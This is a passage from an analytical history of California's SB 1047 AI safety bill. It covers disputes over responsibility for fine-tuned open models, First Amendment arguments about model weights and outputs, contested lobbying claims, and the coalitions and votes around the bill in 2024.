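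Under the bill as it stood in May, the lab would also have had to set requirements for the startup and the other firm, unless it qualified for an exemption.

In the $12 million case, the other firm meets only one of the August text's two conditions. It spends more than $10 million but uses well under 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, so the lab remains responsible. If computing prices fell by two-thirds, the same money would buy about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the firm would become a developer. Anthropic's formula would have made it one even without the price drop, because the threshold would be $11 million, 10 percent of the lab's costs.

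The final text probably contains a drafting error that affects the startup. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a version fine-tuned for $2 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz assumed that cheap fine-tuning remained the original developer's responsibility. The lab would gain little from the literal reading, because its safety protocol had to deal with later modifications and a court could still find that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

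If the startup's version helped someone kill many people, the attorney general could sue the lab. The state would have to show that the lab had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had materially enabled the attack. The lab could be fined up to $11 million for a first violation and could also owe damages. The startup that removed the safeguards would not have violated SB 1047, although ordinary criminal and negligence law would still apply to it.

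### Critics who stayed opposed

Some critics were still objecting to provisions that the legislature had already changed. In early August, CalChamber (2024) quoted Fei-Fei Li's warning that a "kill switch" would discourage students and researchers, who already had much less data and computing than large companies. By then the shutdown duty had excluded downloaded copies for two months. But Li also worried that universities would lose access to good models. The amendment did not settle that, because researchers would still lose access if a lab kept its weights private for fear of liability.

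On August 8, a week before the last amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open software and open models, wrote to Wiener. They supported CalCompute and thanked his staff for talking to them, but asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". They objected to requiring developers to identify tests "sufficient" to show that a model and its derivatives were safe. They also asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", rules on how regulators would update the thresholds, and a broader definition of open-source AI, since many open models come with some restrictions on use.

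The August amendments addressed part of this criticism. They replaced the disputed phrase with "reasonable care" and required developers to describe a testing procedure instead of naming in advance which tests would be sufficient. The final text no longer defined open-source AI.

As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla welcomed "many of the positive changes" but said the bill would still harm open source. Its one specific example was that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the computing thresholds without any statutory requirement to update them as AI proved safe. This example was weak because the final bill required yearly updates that reflected technological developments and the scientific literature, and the updated thresholds had to apply to models that posed significant risk. The board also had no power to lower the $100 million and $10 million figures.

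Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had criticized the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 7, before the final amendments (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 19, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, told the Assembly's speaker that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they praised the new public reporting (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They still opposed the bill because they thought it would push developers toward closed models and strengthen the largest companies. They also argued that if California restricted the release of dangerous derivatives, someone could publish them in another state and Californians could download them. This is a serious objection to regulating open weights state by state, but Wiener could not have met it with an amendment.

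Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill since its introduction, had hoped for a compromise and thought Anthropic's letter sensible. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in Hyperdimensional, he concluded that the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name" because state guidance would become binding in practice. He also complained about the yearly statement of compliance, in which developers had to assess the risk that their safety protocol would fall short. He argued that this would in effect force developers of open models to admit in writing that open weights are less secure, and that others could use the admission against them.

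Ball's deeper disagreement was about evidence. He wanted policy to respond to known facts, and he did not think anyone had shown that models were dangerous enough to justify the bill, so better drafting was unlikely to win him over. He acknowledged that part of his reaction came from facing any compromise on a bill he considered fundamentally flawed.

### Responsibility for cheap fine-tuning

The thresholds left one dispute unresolved, over the startup in the worked example. Lee doubted that Meta could stop a stranger from fine-tuning its models to remove their refusals. He wrote that if Meta had to certify that altered versions posed no unreasonable risk, it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

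Removing safeguards costs so little that no dollar threshold could solve this. A threshold low enough to make the startup responsible would also cover students and small companies who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, while a high one would protect them but leave the lab responsible. Exempting both the small developers and the lab would have left nobody responsible under the bill for the most likely route to misuse. Wiener and the sponsors protected the small developers and left the duty with the lab.

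Critics compared AI developers with the makers of other general-purpose tools. Lee observed that people can turn trucks into bombs, yet nobody asks truck manufacturers to certify that their trucks will never be used that way. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face made the same point using the example of a word processor used to write a ransom note. Anthropic had already replied to such comparisons. It argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically prevent a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

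Anthropic's argument is persuasive for a closed model but weaker for an open one, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the training the argument relies on. The lab still controls whether to publish, and it can fine-tune its own model before release to see what a stranger could make of it. If it finds nothing dangerous, it has a strong claim to have taken reasonable care. If it finds that cheap fine-tuning turns the model into a useful guide to making a biological weapon, it may have no adequate safeguard except not publishing.

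Supporters thought that was the right result. Mowshowitz told Lee, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." In his view, anyone who thought any fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility was really arguing that open developers should have none. This was franker than Wiener's assurances that the bill would not harm open source. Ball called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" and wished its supporters would be more open about its effect on them.

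Ball feared that the reasonable care standard would in practice become strict liability, making developers liable however careful they had been. That overstates what the text required, since the state would have to show that the developer had been careless. But a court might decide that publishing a model with easily removed safeguards was itself careless, and a cautious developer would have to plan for that.

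Lee also suggested that future models might help companies defend against more cyberattacks than they enabled, but he doubted that a developer could rely on this in court. The August wording probably made the argument more likely to succeed, because courts in negligence cases often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. But the final bill did not mention the benefits of open release, so a developer would have had to risk releasing a model without clear guidance on whether a court would consider them.

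### Complaints that the bill was too weak

The amendments also disappointed people who wanted a strong law. In June, Mowshowitz wrote that the bill was "severely weakened", and he blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about it. He welcomed the 25 percent rule and most of the clarifications. He objected to the $100 million test because it would exempt increasingly powerful models as computing became cheaper, whereas the May version would have covered more models as training methods improved. He still expected the change to have little practical effect, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million.

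Lee, who worried about the bill's effect on open models, thought its $100 million spending test might make the law ineffective. Companies were learning to get better results from less computing, and if they never needed to spend that much on a model, the bill would not apply to anyone. He thought that people who feared powerful AI should count this as a failure, since any danger depends on a model's capabilities rather than its cost.

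The August limit on fines may have been a greater loss. The state could no longer fine a developer for ignoring its own safety protocol until the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. If the harm were mass casualties, the fine would come late, and at 10 percent of the computing cost it would be small beside the damage. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm, which was one of the few strong powers left in the bill for preventing a catastrophe. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic described that power as "a vector for overreach". Mowshowitz accepted the compromise and called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

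## Summer 2024: rebutting the claim that SB 1047 was a prior restraint

The open-source amendments changed what a developer had to do before publishing a model, but they could not satisfy critics who thought the First Amendment barred the state from setting any such conditions. Wiener did not address that argument in his open letters of May and July 2024, but three law professors did.

### The constitutional objection

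The objection was circulating by mid-May, when Will Rinehart, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, complained in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) that almost nobody was discussing the bill's "dubious constitutionality". He relied on the encryption cases Bernstein and Junger. He called Bernstein the benchmark but did not mention that the court had withdrawn the opinion.

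A strong version of the prior-restraint argument starts with the point that model weights are computer code. Researchers share them to show each other what they have built and let others study it, which is much the same reason the court in Junger gave for protecting source code.

The next part of the argument concerns a model's output, which is mostly text and images. A machine has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive information, and many use its answers in their own writing. If a law keeps a model off the market because of a few dangerous answers, users also lose access to all its harmless ones.

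Finally, SB 1047 applied before publication. A developer had to meet a safety standard that nobody could state precisely, and the state could sue if the developer misjudged it. A cautious company would therefore hold back some models that the law allowed. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints partly because the public never sees what a speaker holds back, so it cannot judge whether the restraint was necessary.

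Rinehart also cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought there was a "good (though untested) argument" that companies have a First Amendment right to train models on lawfully gathered data. If courts accepted that argument, the objection would apply to the bill's rules on training as well as its rules on release.

The Chamber of Progress pressed the objection hardest but supported it badly. It called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint on the creation of speech" and cited two Supreme Court cases, Reno v. ACLU and Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, to show that programming language is speech. Reno concerned indecent material on the internet, and Brown concerned a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, so neither case is about code. Junger would have been a much better citation. In its formal letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee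 that March, the Chamber of Progress (2024) had made no free-speech argument, complaining instead that the bill regulated developers rather than the people who misuse their models.

Jess Miers, formerly the Chamber's legal counsel, made a different version of the case that September in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. She compared AI services to social media platforms, which have a First Amendment right to decide what to show their users. This would give developers their own speech claim, because a company that trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain tone is making choices about content.

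The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) raised a related point about the federal ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems. Anything posted online is available abroad, so an export control could in effect ban publishing a model's weights. The ACLU made the point in a letter to a House committee on May 21, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047. Three other groups signed the letter, including EFF, whose own letter on SB 1047 two months earlier had not mentioned the First Amendment.

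The letter said only that the federal ENFORCE Act "may" raise First Amendment concerns, and it acknowledged a "robust debate" about whether publishing some parts of a model is speech. It avoided that debate by pointing out that the Act covered whole AI systems, including the source code that Junger protects. This argument would have been less useful against SB 1047, which probably left developers free to publish their training code without the weights. The letter also objected that the ENFORCE Act listed weapons and cyberattacks only as examples of the risks it covered. SB 1047 was more specific, although its clause on comparably severe harms was open to the same complaint.

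### Weights as speech

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) answered the objection in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published June 7 in the legal publication Lawfare. They disagreed with each other about whether SB 1047 was good policy, so their agreement that it was constitutional deserves more weight than a supporter's brief.

Salib and colleagues began with the fact that training, not a human, produces a model's weights, and nobody can read the result. A group of leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin to interpret one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expression when someone intends to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. Someone who posts a file of weights seems to meet neither condition. Salib and colleagues compared weights to machine code, which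 processors run, rather than to source code, which programmers write and read.

Courts do protect some works that have no particular message, such as abstract paintings and instrumental music. Researchers also learn from studying weights. But nobody chooses the individual weights the way a painter chooses what goes on the canvas, and publishing them for research is more like sending another laboratory a sample than sending it a paper. The professors have the better argument here, though no binding decision had settled the matter when they wrote.

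### Outputs, and the people who read them

Salib and colleagues argued that a model's outputs don't express the views of its developer or its user. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of a crop pest that OpenAI's engineers know nothing about. It can name Paul as the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. Salib and colleagues contrasted this with a narrative video game, whose makers have something particular to convey. Because of that difference, Brown gives little support to the Chamber of Progress's argument.

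In their view, a general-purpose model is a tool for composing and refining human expression, and the First Amendment protects such tools less strongly than it protects speech. They thought the tools still had some protection, and wrote that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems from criticizing the government.

The argument overgeneralizes about developers. Companies work hard on how their models behave, and a law that dictated a model's answers on abortion would interfere with something very like editorial judgment. But SB 1047 addressed weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and it is hard to imagine a company defending help with those as editorial policy.

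The argument from users' rights is harder to dismiss. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that AI output deserves protection mainly because users have a right to read it and use it in their own speech. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the developer meant anything by the output. Salib and colleagues accepted that listeners have rights, but thought that courts would review a safety law like SB 1047 deferentially.

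A federal trial judge in Florida considered both questions in 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. She let the chatbot's operator invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Each side can cite part of the ruling, which does not bind other courts.

### Function and the level of scrutiny

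The professors next argued that even if weights or outputs are partly expressive, the bill restricted models because of what they can do, and courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of that kind on source code. The ACLU's letter cites one such case, Universal City Studios v. Corley, for the principle that code is speech. The court did say that, but it also upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

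Salib and colleagues expected a court to apply intermediate scrutiny. They thought the state's interest was easily important enough, since the Supreme Court has accepted interests as modest as preserving access to broadcast television. They also thought the bill was tailored closely enough to that interest, because it was limited to preventing the harmful use of dangerous capabilities, and intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. The interest must also be unrelated to suppressing free expression, and they saw the bill as aimed only at what models can do.

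This argument works well for weights but less well for outputs, because if a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the danger lies in what the explanation tells the reader. A court could conclude that a rule against such explanations restricts speech based on its content, and apply strict scrutiny.

The professors' fallback argument was that the Supreme Court allows restrictions on some very dangerous speech, such as speech that is part of a crime or that materially assists foreign terrorists. But those cases usually involve a speaker who means to help, or who at least knows whom he is helping. A company that posts model weights for anyone to download may have neither that intent nor that knowledge. California might have won even under strict scrutiny, since preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, but it would have had to show that no narrower law would serve that interest.

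The professors acknowledged that the bill "does restrict some open sourcing", because developers probably could not maintain the required safeguards once a model's weights were public. They added that nobody could reliably stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, so if testers got a model to design a new bioweapon, its developer might have to shelve the model until safety methods improved. They considered this as constitutional as a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, even if the ban kept protesters from burning effigies until it rained.

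They also said California could not legally reject every developer's safety certification without reading it, or set a standard so high that no model could pass. They saw nothing of that sort in the bill.

### Was it a prior restraint?

The Lawfare article never uses the term "prior restraint". The term doesn't apply if model weights are not speech, but a reader who thinks they are would want to know whether SB 1047 worked like the licensing scheme in Bernstein.

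SB 1047 mostly did not impose a prior restraint, because developers did not have to wait for the state's approval. An official who thought a developer had judged its own model badly had to go to court. In the professors' example, regulators reject certifications, but the bill did not give regulators that power.

One draft came closer to licensing. In June, shortly after the Lawfare article appeared, the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed text that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The auditor would have been a private firm, but a critic could fairly have called the certificate a license. The final bill required yearly audits but did not make release depend on a certificate.

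The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction and, in some circumstances, an order to delete a model's weights. Although a court order that forbids publication is a classic form of prior restraint, a judge would have to hear evidence about a particular model before issuing one. People who believe courts should intervene only after publication would still object, but this is much narrower than a general requirement to get permission before publishing.

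The professors also did not address the bill's disclosure duties. LawAI notes that disclosure laws in general can face First Amendment scrutiny of their own.

Rinehart also raised a legal objection that might have caused California more trouble than the one about speech. He cited the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, who thought the bill's rules on cloud customers' records appeared to violate the federal Stored Communications Act. The government generally needs a subpoena or court order to get such records, but the bill let officials have them on request. The professors did not discuss this because it is not a First Amendment question.

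### Evidence of danger

Salib and colleagues took it as obvious that preventing the catastrophes named in the bill was a substantial interest. They did not ask how much evidence the state would need to show that AI models could help cause those catastrophes.

The ACLU argued in its letter on the ENFORCE Act that under heightened scrutiny the government must show that the risks are not speculative, and that there was no evidence beyond "speculative supposition" that AI systems appreciably increased the risk from weapons or cyberattacks. The letter quoted its standard of proof from an opinion that Justice David Souter wrote separately from the majority. A court would not be bound to apply that standard, but a judge would probably still want more evidence than a legislator's fears.

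Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that safety testing suggested current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs. When the Chamber of Progress wrote that the threats had "no basis in reality", the committee's analysts pointed to a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. The statement was a good answer to the charge that the danger was imaginary, but in court, results from tests of actual models would be much stronger evidence.

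In August, trade groups again called the harms "theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), saying there was no real-world example of anyone misusing such a model to cause mass casualties. This was fair, but the same objection would apply to any law meant to prevent a first disaster. The groups also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding was irrelevant to much of the bill, because a model can help someone misuse what it already knows without learning anything new.

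### Wiener's argument with the investors

While the professors addressed the constitutional objection, Wiener was arguing with investors about what the bill said. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator had written an open letter that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The open letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

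Wiener replied to both firms on July 1. He called the jail claim "categorically false" and went through their other statements one by one. He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. A few days later he told Fortune, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

The chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on August 2 with a fourteen-page letter. It made several constitutional arguments, including that the bill was too vague and that it burdened interstate commerce more than it benefited California, but it did not claim that model weights or outputs are speech. It cited Reno only on the chilling effect of unclear laws. The letter may have left out the prior-restraint argument for other reasons, but lawyers for such a determined opponent would probably have used it if they thought it was strong.

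The lawyers also argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, because nothing in the text limited it to companies doing business there and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. Wiener had told the firms that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The June draft defined a developer simply as a person who trained a covered model, so the lawyers were right that it did not contain the limit Wiener described. But their argument is hard to reconcile with their interstate commerce argument, since a law that companies can avoid by moving away does not regulate much of the country.

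### False claims and contestable ones

The journalist Garrison Lovely sided with Wiener that summer. His *Lies and deception* accused Andreessen Horowitz of building its campaign on two false claims, one about proving that models were safe and the other about shutdowns. In late September, Brookings examined four alleged misrepresentations and was more cautious than Lovely about the shutdown claim. Some of the disputed statements, including one by Wiener, were plainly wrong, while the accuracy of others depended on how one read an unclear text.

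| Claim | Who made it | What the bill provided at the time | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Y Combinator | Perjury required a statement that the signer knew was false | False |
| Developers must prove that a model can't possibly be used for the listed harms | Andreessen Horowitz, according to Lovely | "Reasonable assurance", which did not mean certainty | False |
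| Anyone who modifies a covered model in any way is subject to the law | Andreessen Horowitz | Fine-tuning made someone a developer only at 3 × 10^25 FLOPs or more | False |
| The state can sue only if a catastrophe occurs | Wiener | The attorney general could also sue over negligent safety practices before any harm | False |
| The bill imposes criminal liability in some cases | Andreessen Horowitz | True of deliberate lies in a certification | Accurate but easy to misread |
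| The shutdown duty reaches models outside the developer's control | Andreessen Horowitz | Limited for derivatives, unclear for the original model | Contestable until August |
| Only models that cost over $100 million are covered | Wiener | True of new models; the fine-tuning test had no cost condition until August | Mostly accurate |

Andreessen Horowitz granted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it predicted that lawyers would tell the officers who signed the certifications to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents less informative. This was a better argument than the slogan about jail, and it was a good reason to drop the threat of perjury even if honest developers would not go to prison.

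The Chamber of Progress blurred the difference between lying and having a model misused when it quoted Dean Ball, who wrote that a developer whose model had drafted a phishing email "might be investigated for perjury". Such a developer could be investigated but has not lied to anyone. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because intent is hard to prove, though some people worried about what an ambitious prosecutor might do.

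The investors' lawyers were right that the June wording on shutdowns left a gap, which the legislature closed later in August. Wiener could reply that an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the shutdown duty already excluded downloaded copies. Brookings concluded that the wording could have confused people. The lawyers' claim that a kill switch would give hackers a way into every model was less convincing, because the California State Assembly's analysts had already explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running the model instead of into the model.

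The dispute about startups was partly about what counts as a startup. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several young AI companies had raised well over $100 million, largely to train models. The bill's test was spending $100 million on computing for a single model, which these companies would not necessarily do. But some might, and Wiener's usual contrast between startups and large labs left them out.

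The firm also misread the thresholds. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning, and none of the three models came close to the higher threshold for new models. GPT-4, which the firm counted as a likely third, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs by Rinehart's figures, which is below even the fine-tuning threshold.

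Wiener's claim to the firms that the bill did nothing to stifle open-source development was also contestable. It was close to true for models below the thresholds, but for the most powerful models it contradicted the law professors who were defending the bill's constitutionality. Brookings also accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It cited an estimate that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

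Andreessen Horowitz overstated its case when it claimed that the bill contained no protections for open source, since the bill limited the requirement to shut down derivatives. The firm also warned that the bill's advisory committee on open source would write guidelines that courts might hold against developers. But the June draft confined those guidelines to models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm.

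Some false claims about SB 1047 had been nearly true of an earlier draft. House Democrats wrote that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to their letter, called this "outright false", because the bill did not make the guidance mandatory and the federal standards agency had published some in July. In the spring, however, the bill had required developers to implement all such guidance. The June amendments required them only to consider it. The bill went through ten major revisions in seven months, so a critic could easily quote outdated text.

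### Whether the rebuttals changed anyone's mind

These exchanges contain no evidence that a critic withdrew a claim. Andreessen Horowitz came closest with its concession about perjury, but it insisted that its original statement was not misleading. Lofgren and Eshoo were friendlier in their second letter, but they credited the amendments rather than any correction of the facts.

The constitutional argument also changed little. On September 9, Rinehart (2024) wrote in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* that the bill "likely runs afoul of the First Amendment" and that its supporters were "just glossing over" the problem. He did not mention the Lawfare article, published three months earlier. He added that requiring a kill switch "inherently involves" the First Amendment, but did not explain what a shutdown mechanism expresses. He had a point about the campaign,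 however. He had spoken to about a dozen people working for the bill, and only one knew about the free-speech objection, having learned of it from him.

Miers did not address the professors' distinction between weights and source code either. She wrote in Techdirt that the bill that had reached Newsom included the "positive safety determination," which the legislature had removed months before her article. She also called BERT a covered model, but BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018, and it cost far less than $100 million to train.

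There is also no evidence that the professors influenced legislators. The California State Assembly's privacy committee considered the bill less than two weeks after their article appeared. Its analysts' comments are almost entirely about definitions, thresholds and who would be responsible for what, and do not discuss the First Amendment. The analysts wrote that the shutdown clause had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers, and responded by rewriting it.

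The legislature also responded to some of the false claims by changing the bill's text instead of relying on the rebuttals. Brookings thought misrepresentation probably contributed to the removal of the "reasonable assurance" standard, which critics had described as a demand for proof, and that the change would likely lead to less rigor about safety. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also asked for the change, and it had not misdescribed the standard. The legislature removed the perjury clause at the same time, though Brookings doubted this would make much difference.

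## August to September 2024: seeking allies, the votes and the veto

By August, SB 1047's backers had amended the bill repeatedly and argued with its critics for months, but Anthropic was the only prominent critic whose position had changed much. The backers were also trying to recruit people the remaining critics respected. After the Assembly passed the bill, Wiener said he had "worked hard all year, with open source advocates, Anthropic, and others" to improve it, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. His statement did not name any of the open-source advocates.

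### Offers to open-source developers

Wiener held the town hall he had promised and announced the June amendments on cost, shutdowns and fine-tuning there. His talks with developers changed the bill but did not win over the best-known open-source groups. Mozilla thanked his staff for the conversations but still objected to the final text.

The bill also offered open-source developers a seat on the Board of Frontier Models. *What is California's SB-1047?* (2024) describes a five-member version of the board, with one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two chosen by legislative leaders. The last amendments before the floor votes appear to have changed only the board's composition, according to LexBlog. The final board had nine members and only one open-source seat, so the open-source community's share of the votes fell from a fifth to a ninth.

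The seat would have carried some power, because the board would have had to approve the state's yearly regulations, including any change to the definition of a covered model. But the governor would have picked the open-source member, and the other eight members could have outvoted them. The seat might have reassured developers who worried about how officials would apply the law, but it did not address the concern that the law's liability rules would stop companies from publishing weights.

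CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, was the backers' most popular offer. EFF, Mozilla and even the Chamber of Progress liked the idea, and it addressed Fei-Fei Li's complaint that academics had too little computing power. By August, however, the bill provided mostly for planning the cluster. CalMatters' *SB 1047* page shows that a consortium was to write a framework for it by January 2026, and only if a later state budget funded the work.

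In late August, eight groups asked Newsom for a veto. Their letter, posted on NetChoice's site, complained that the legislature had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study" that might never lead to anything. The description was fair, and critics could now argue against the bill by citing the one part of it they had wanted.

### Lessig and the professors' letter

Lawrence Lessig was probably the backers' best chance of reaching open-source developers, who could hardly accuse him of not understanding why people share code. Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Creative Commons, whose licenses let authors give the public permission to copy and adapt their work. TIME described him as a founding figure of internet law and a pioneer of the free culture movement. His 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* argued that software controls people's behavior much as law does.

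On August 7, Lawrence Lessig and three computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Bengio and Hinton already supported the bill. Russell wrote a standard AI textbook. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and said it would be a historic mistake to strike out its basic measures. Eight days later, the Appropriations Committee weakened several of those measures.

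The professors pointed out that the bill did not require companies to get a license or an agency's permission to train or release a model. They added that companies would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. These facts support a good reply to the prior-restraint objection, but the professors used them only to show that the bill was light-touch. Their letter does not mention free speech, open source or model weights.

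In his own comments, Lessig did not explain why a founder of the free culture movement could accept limits on publishing some weights. He told TIME by email that legislation would "meet an urgent need" and that California was the best place to take an early lead, because so many of the top AI companies are there. The backers had recruited him without getting his argument on open weights, where it counted most. A short statement from him on that question would have been much harder for open-source developers to ignore.

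The letter gave more space to the claim that the bill would drive startups out of California. The professors repeated Wiener's points about the cost threshold and the companies' own promises, and added that the bill was less restrictive than rules in Europe and China. The groups asking for a veto answered that some of its mandates went further than the EU's AI Act. Both statements could be true, because a bill narrower than the AI Act could still be stricter on a few points.

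In early September, Lessig again backed the bill, joining a larger group of academics who called it a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). He later backed another California AI bill with Hinton, Bengio and colleagues in *The merits of SB 813*.

The backers had more success inside the companies that would have had to comply. On September 9, current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement saying that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test the most powerful models for severe harms. The signers included Jan Leike, a former co-leader of OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. They could speak with authority about whether testing was practical, so their statement was a useful reply to companies that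 called it infeasible, but less useful for answering people who worried that the bill would harm open models.

After the veto, the sponsors counted more than 120 such employees among their supporters, along with over 70 academics, 180 artists and several large unions, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. They also claimed the support of 77 percent of California voters. The coalition was unusually broad for a technical bill, but the screen actors' union's endorsement was unlikely to persuade developers who publish model weights.

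### Where civil-liberties and open-source groups stood

The backers did much worse with organizations that might have raised the free-speech and open-source objections. None of the following groups supported the bill as written.

| Organization | Main concern | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Civil liberties | Support if amended, as of June |
| Oakland Privacy | Civil liberties | Support if amended, as of June |
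| ACLU California Action | Civil liberties | On neither side in the April and June lists |
| AI Alliance | Open development | Opposed |
| fast.ai (Jeremy Howard) | Open development | Opposed |
| Mozilla | Open source | Welcomed the August amendments but still objected |
| Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Open models | Asked in August for changes to the bill's basic structure |

Two civil-liberties groups gave the bill conditional support and none opposed it, while at least two open-source groups opposed it. Revising the rule on cloud customers' records might have turned "support if amended" into full support, giving the backers an ally with a long record of defending code as speech.

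The open-source groups were harder to recruit, because the backers would not give up the original developer's responsibility for altered copies of its model.

### The campaign for a veto

The first large coalition letter against the bill came from free-market policy organizations. The copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics lists ten signers, a former White House economist and nine people from eight organizations. The letter addresses the bill's early June text, which had both the $100 million test and the limited duty exemption.

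The signers objected that the safety determination was impossible, compliance was too expensive, the cost threshold was arbitrary, and the combination of precaution and liability did not suit open source. They were more careful than many critics on the last point, conceding that the bill would not ban any existing open model but predicting "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

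By the end of August the legislature had removed the limited duty exemption, the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, all of which the coalition had attacked. The R Street Institute, a coalition member, then signed the August 27 joint letter urging a veto. Its eight signatories, mostly business associations and think tanks, acknowledged that supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith", but they now argued that the bill's fundamental problem was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

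That position left almost nothing to negotiate. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators more bluntly that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo praised the amendments but still objected to the bill's "underlying construct". Further concessions on wording would probably not have changed any of these opponents' positions.

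The eight groups had smaller complaints that a drafter could have answered. They said nobody could determine the "average market price" of cloud computing because large customers negotiate their own deals, which would leave developers at the mercy of regulators. But the final bill let developers make a reasonable estimate, so only a company very close to the $100 million threshold had much reason to worry.

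Their letter did not make a First Amendment argument or argue about open-source models. NetChoice had the expertise to make a free-speech argument, since it regularly sues states over internet laws on those grounds and had taken two such cases to the Supreme Court that year. The groups probably thought other arguments would work better on Newsom.

The open-source case reached him through a separate *Open Letter*, which argued that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". By mid-September it had 228 signatures, though at least four people appear on the list twice. Some signers had opposed the bill from the start, including partners at Andreessen Horowitz and a lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress. Many others build or study open models, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, and seven people from Black Forest Labs, which publishes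 image models.

Several signers left messages for Newsom, the most precise of them from Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia. He wrote that the open-source community depends on models that large companies train and give away, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those companies to keep doing so. None of the thresholds that protected small developers resolved this objection, because a startup with no duties under the bill would still suffer if Meta stopped publishing weights.

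Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had also signed the June letter, argued that the reasonable care standard would freeze safety practices, because companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable and the safest guess would be to copy everyone else. The final text listed several factors for courts to consider. The comparison with competitors' protocols supported his argument, but the factor covering how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks would have rewarded a company for doing better than the others.

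Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, compared the bill to the 1990s export rules that treated encryption as a munition. The Bernstein case challenged those rules, but he used the comparison to argue that they had been foolish and that his company could leave California. Even among open-source developers, the practical objection was more prominent than the constitutional one.

### The votes

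LegiScan's *Votes* records that the Senate first passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. It then passed the Assembly's privacy committee 8 to 0 in June and the judiciary committee 9 to 1 in July.

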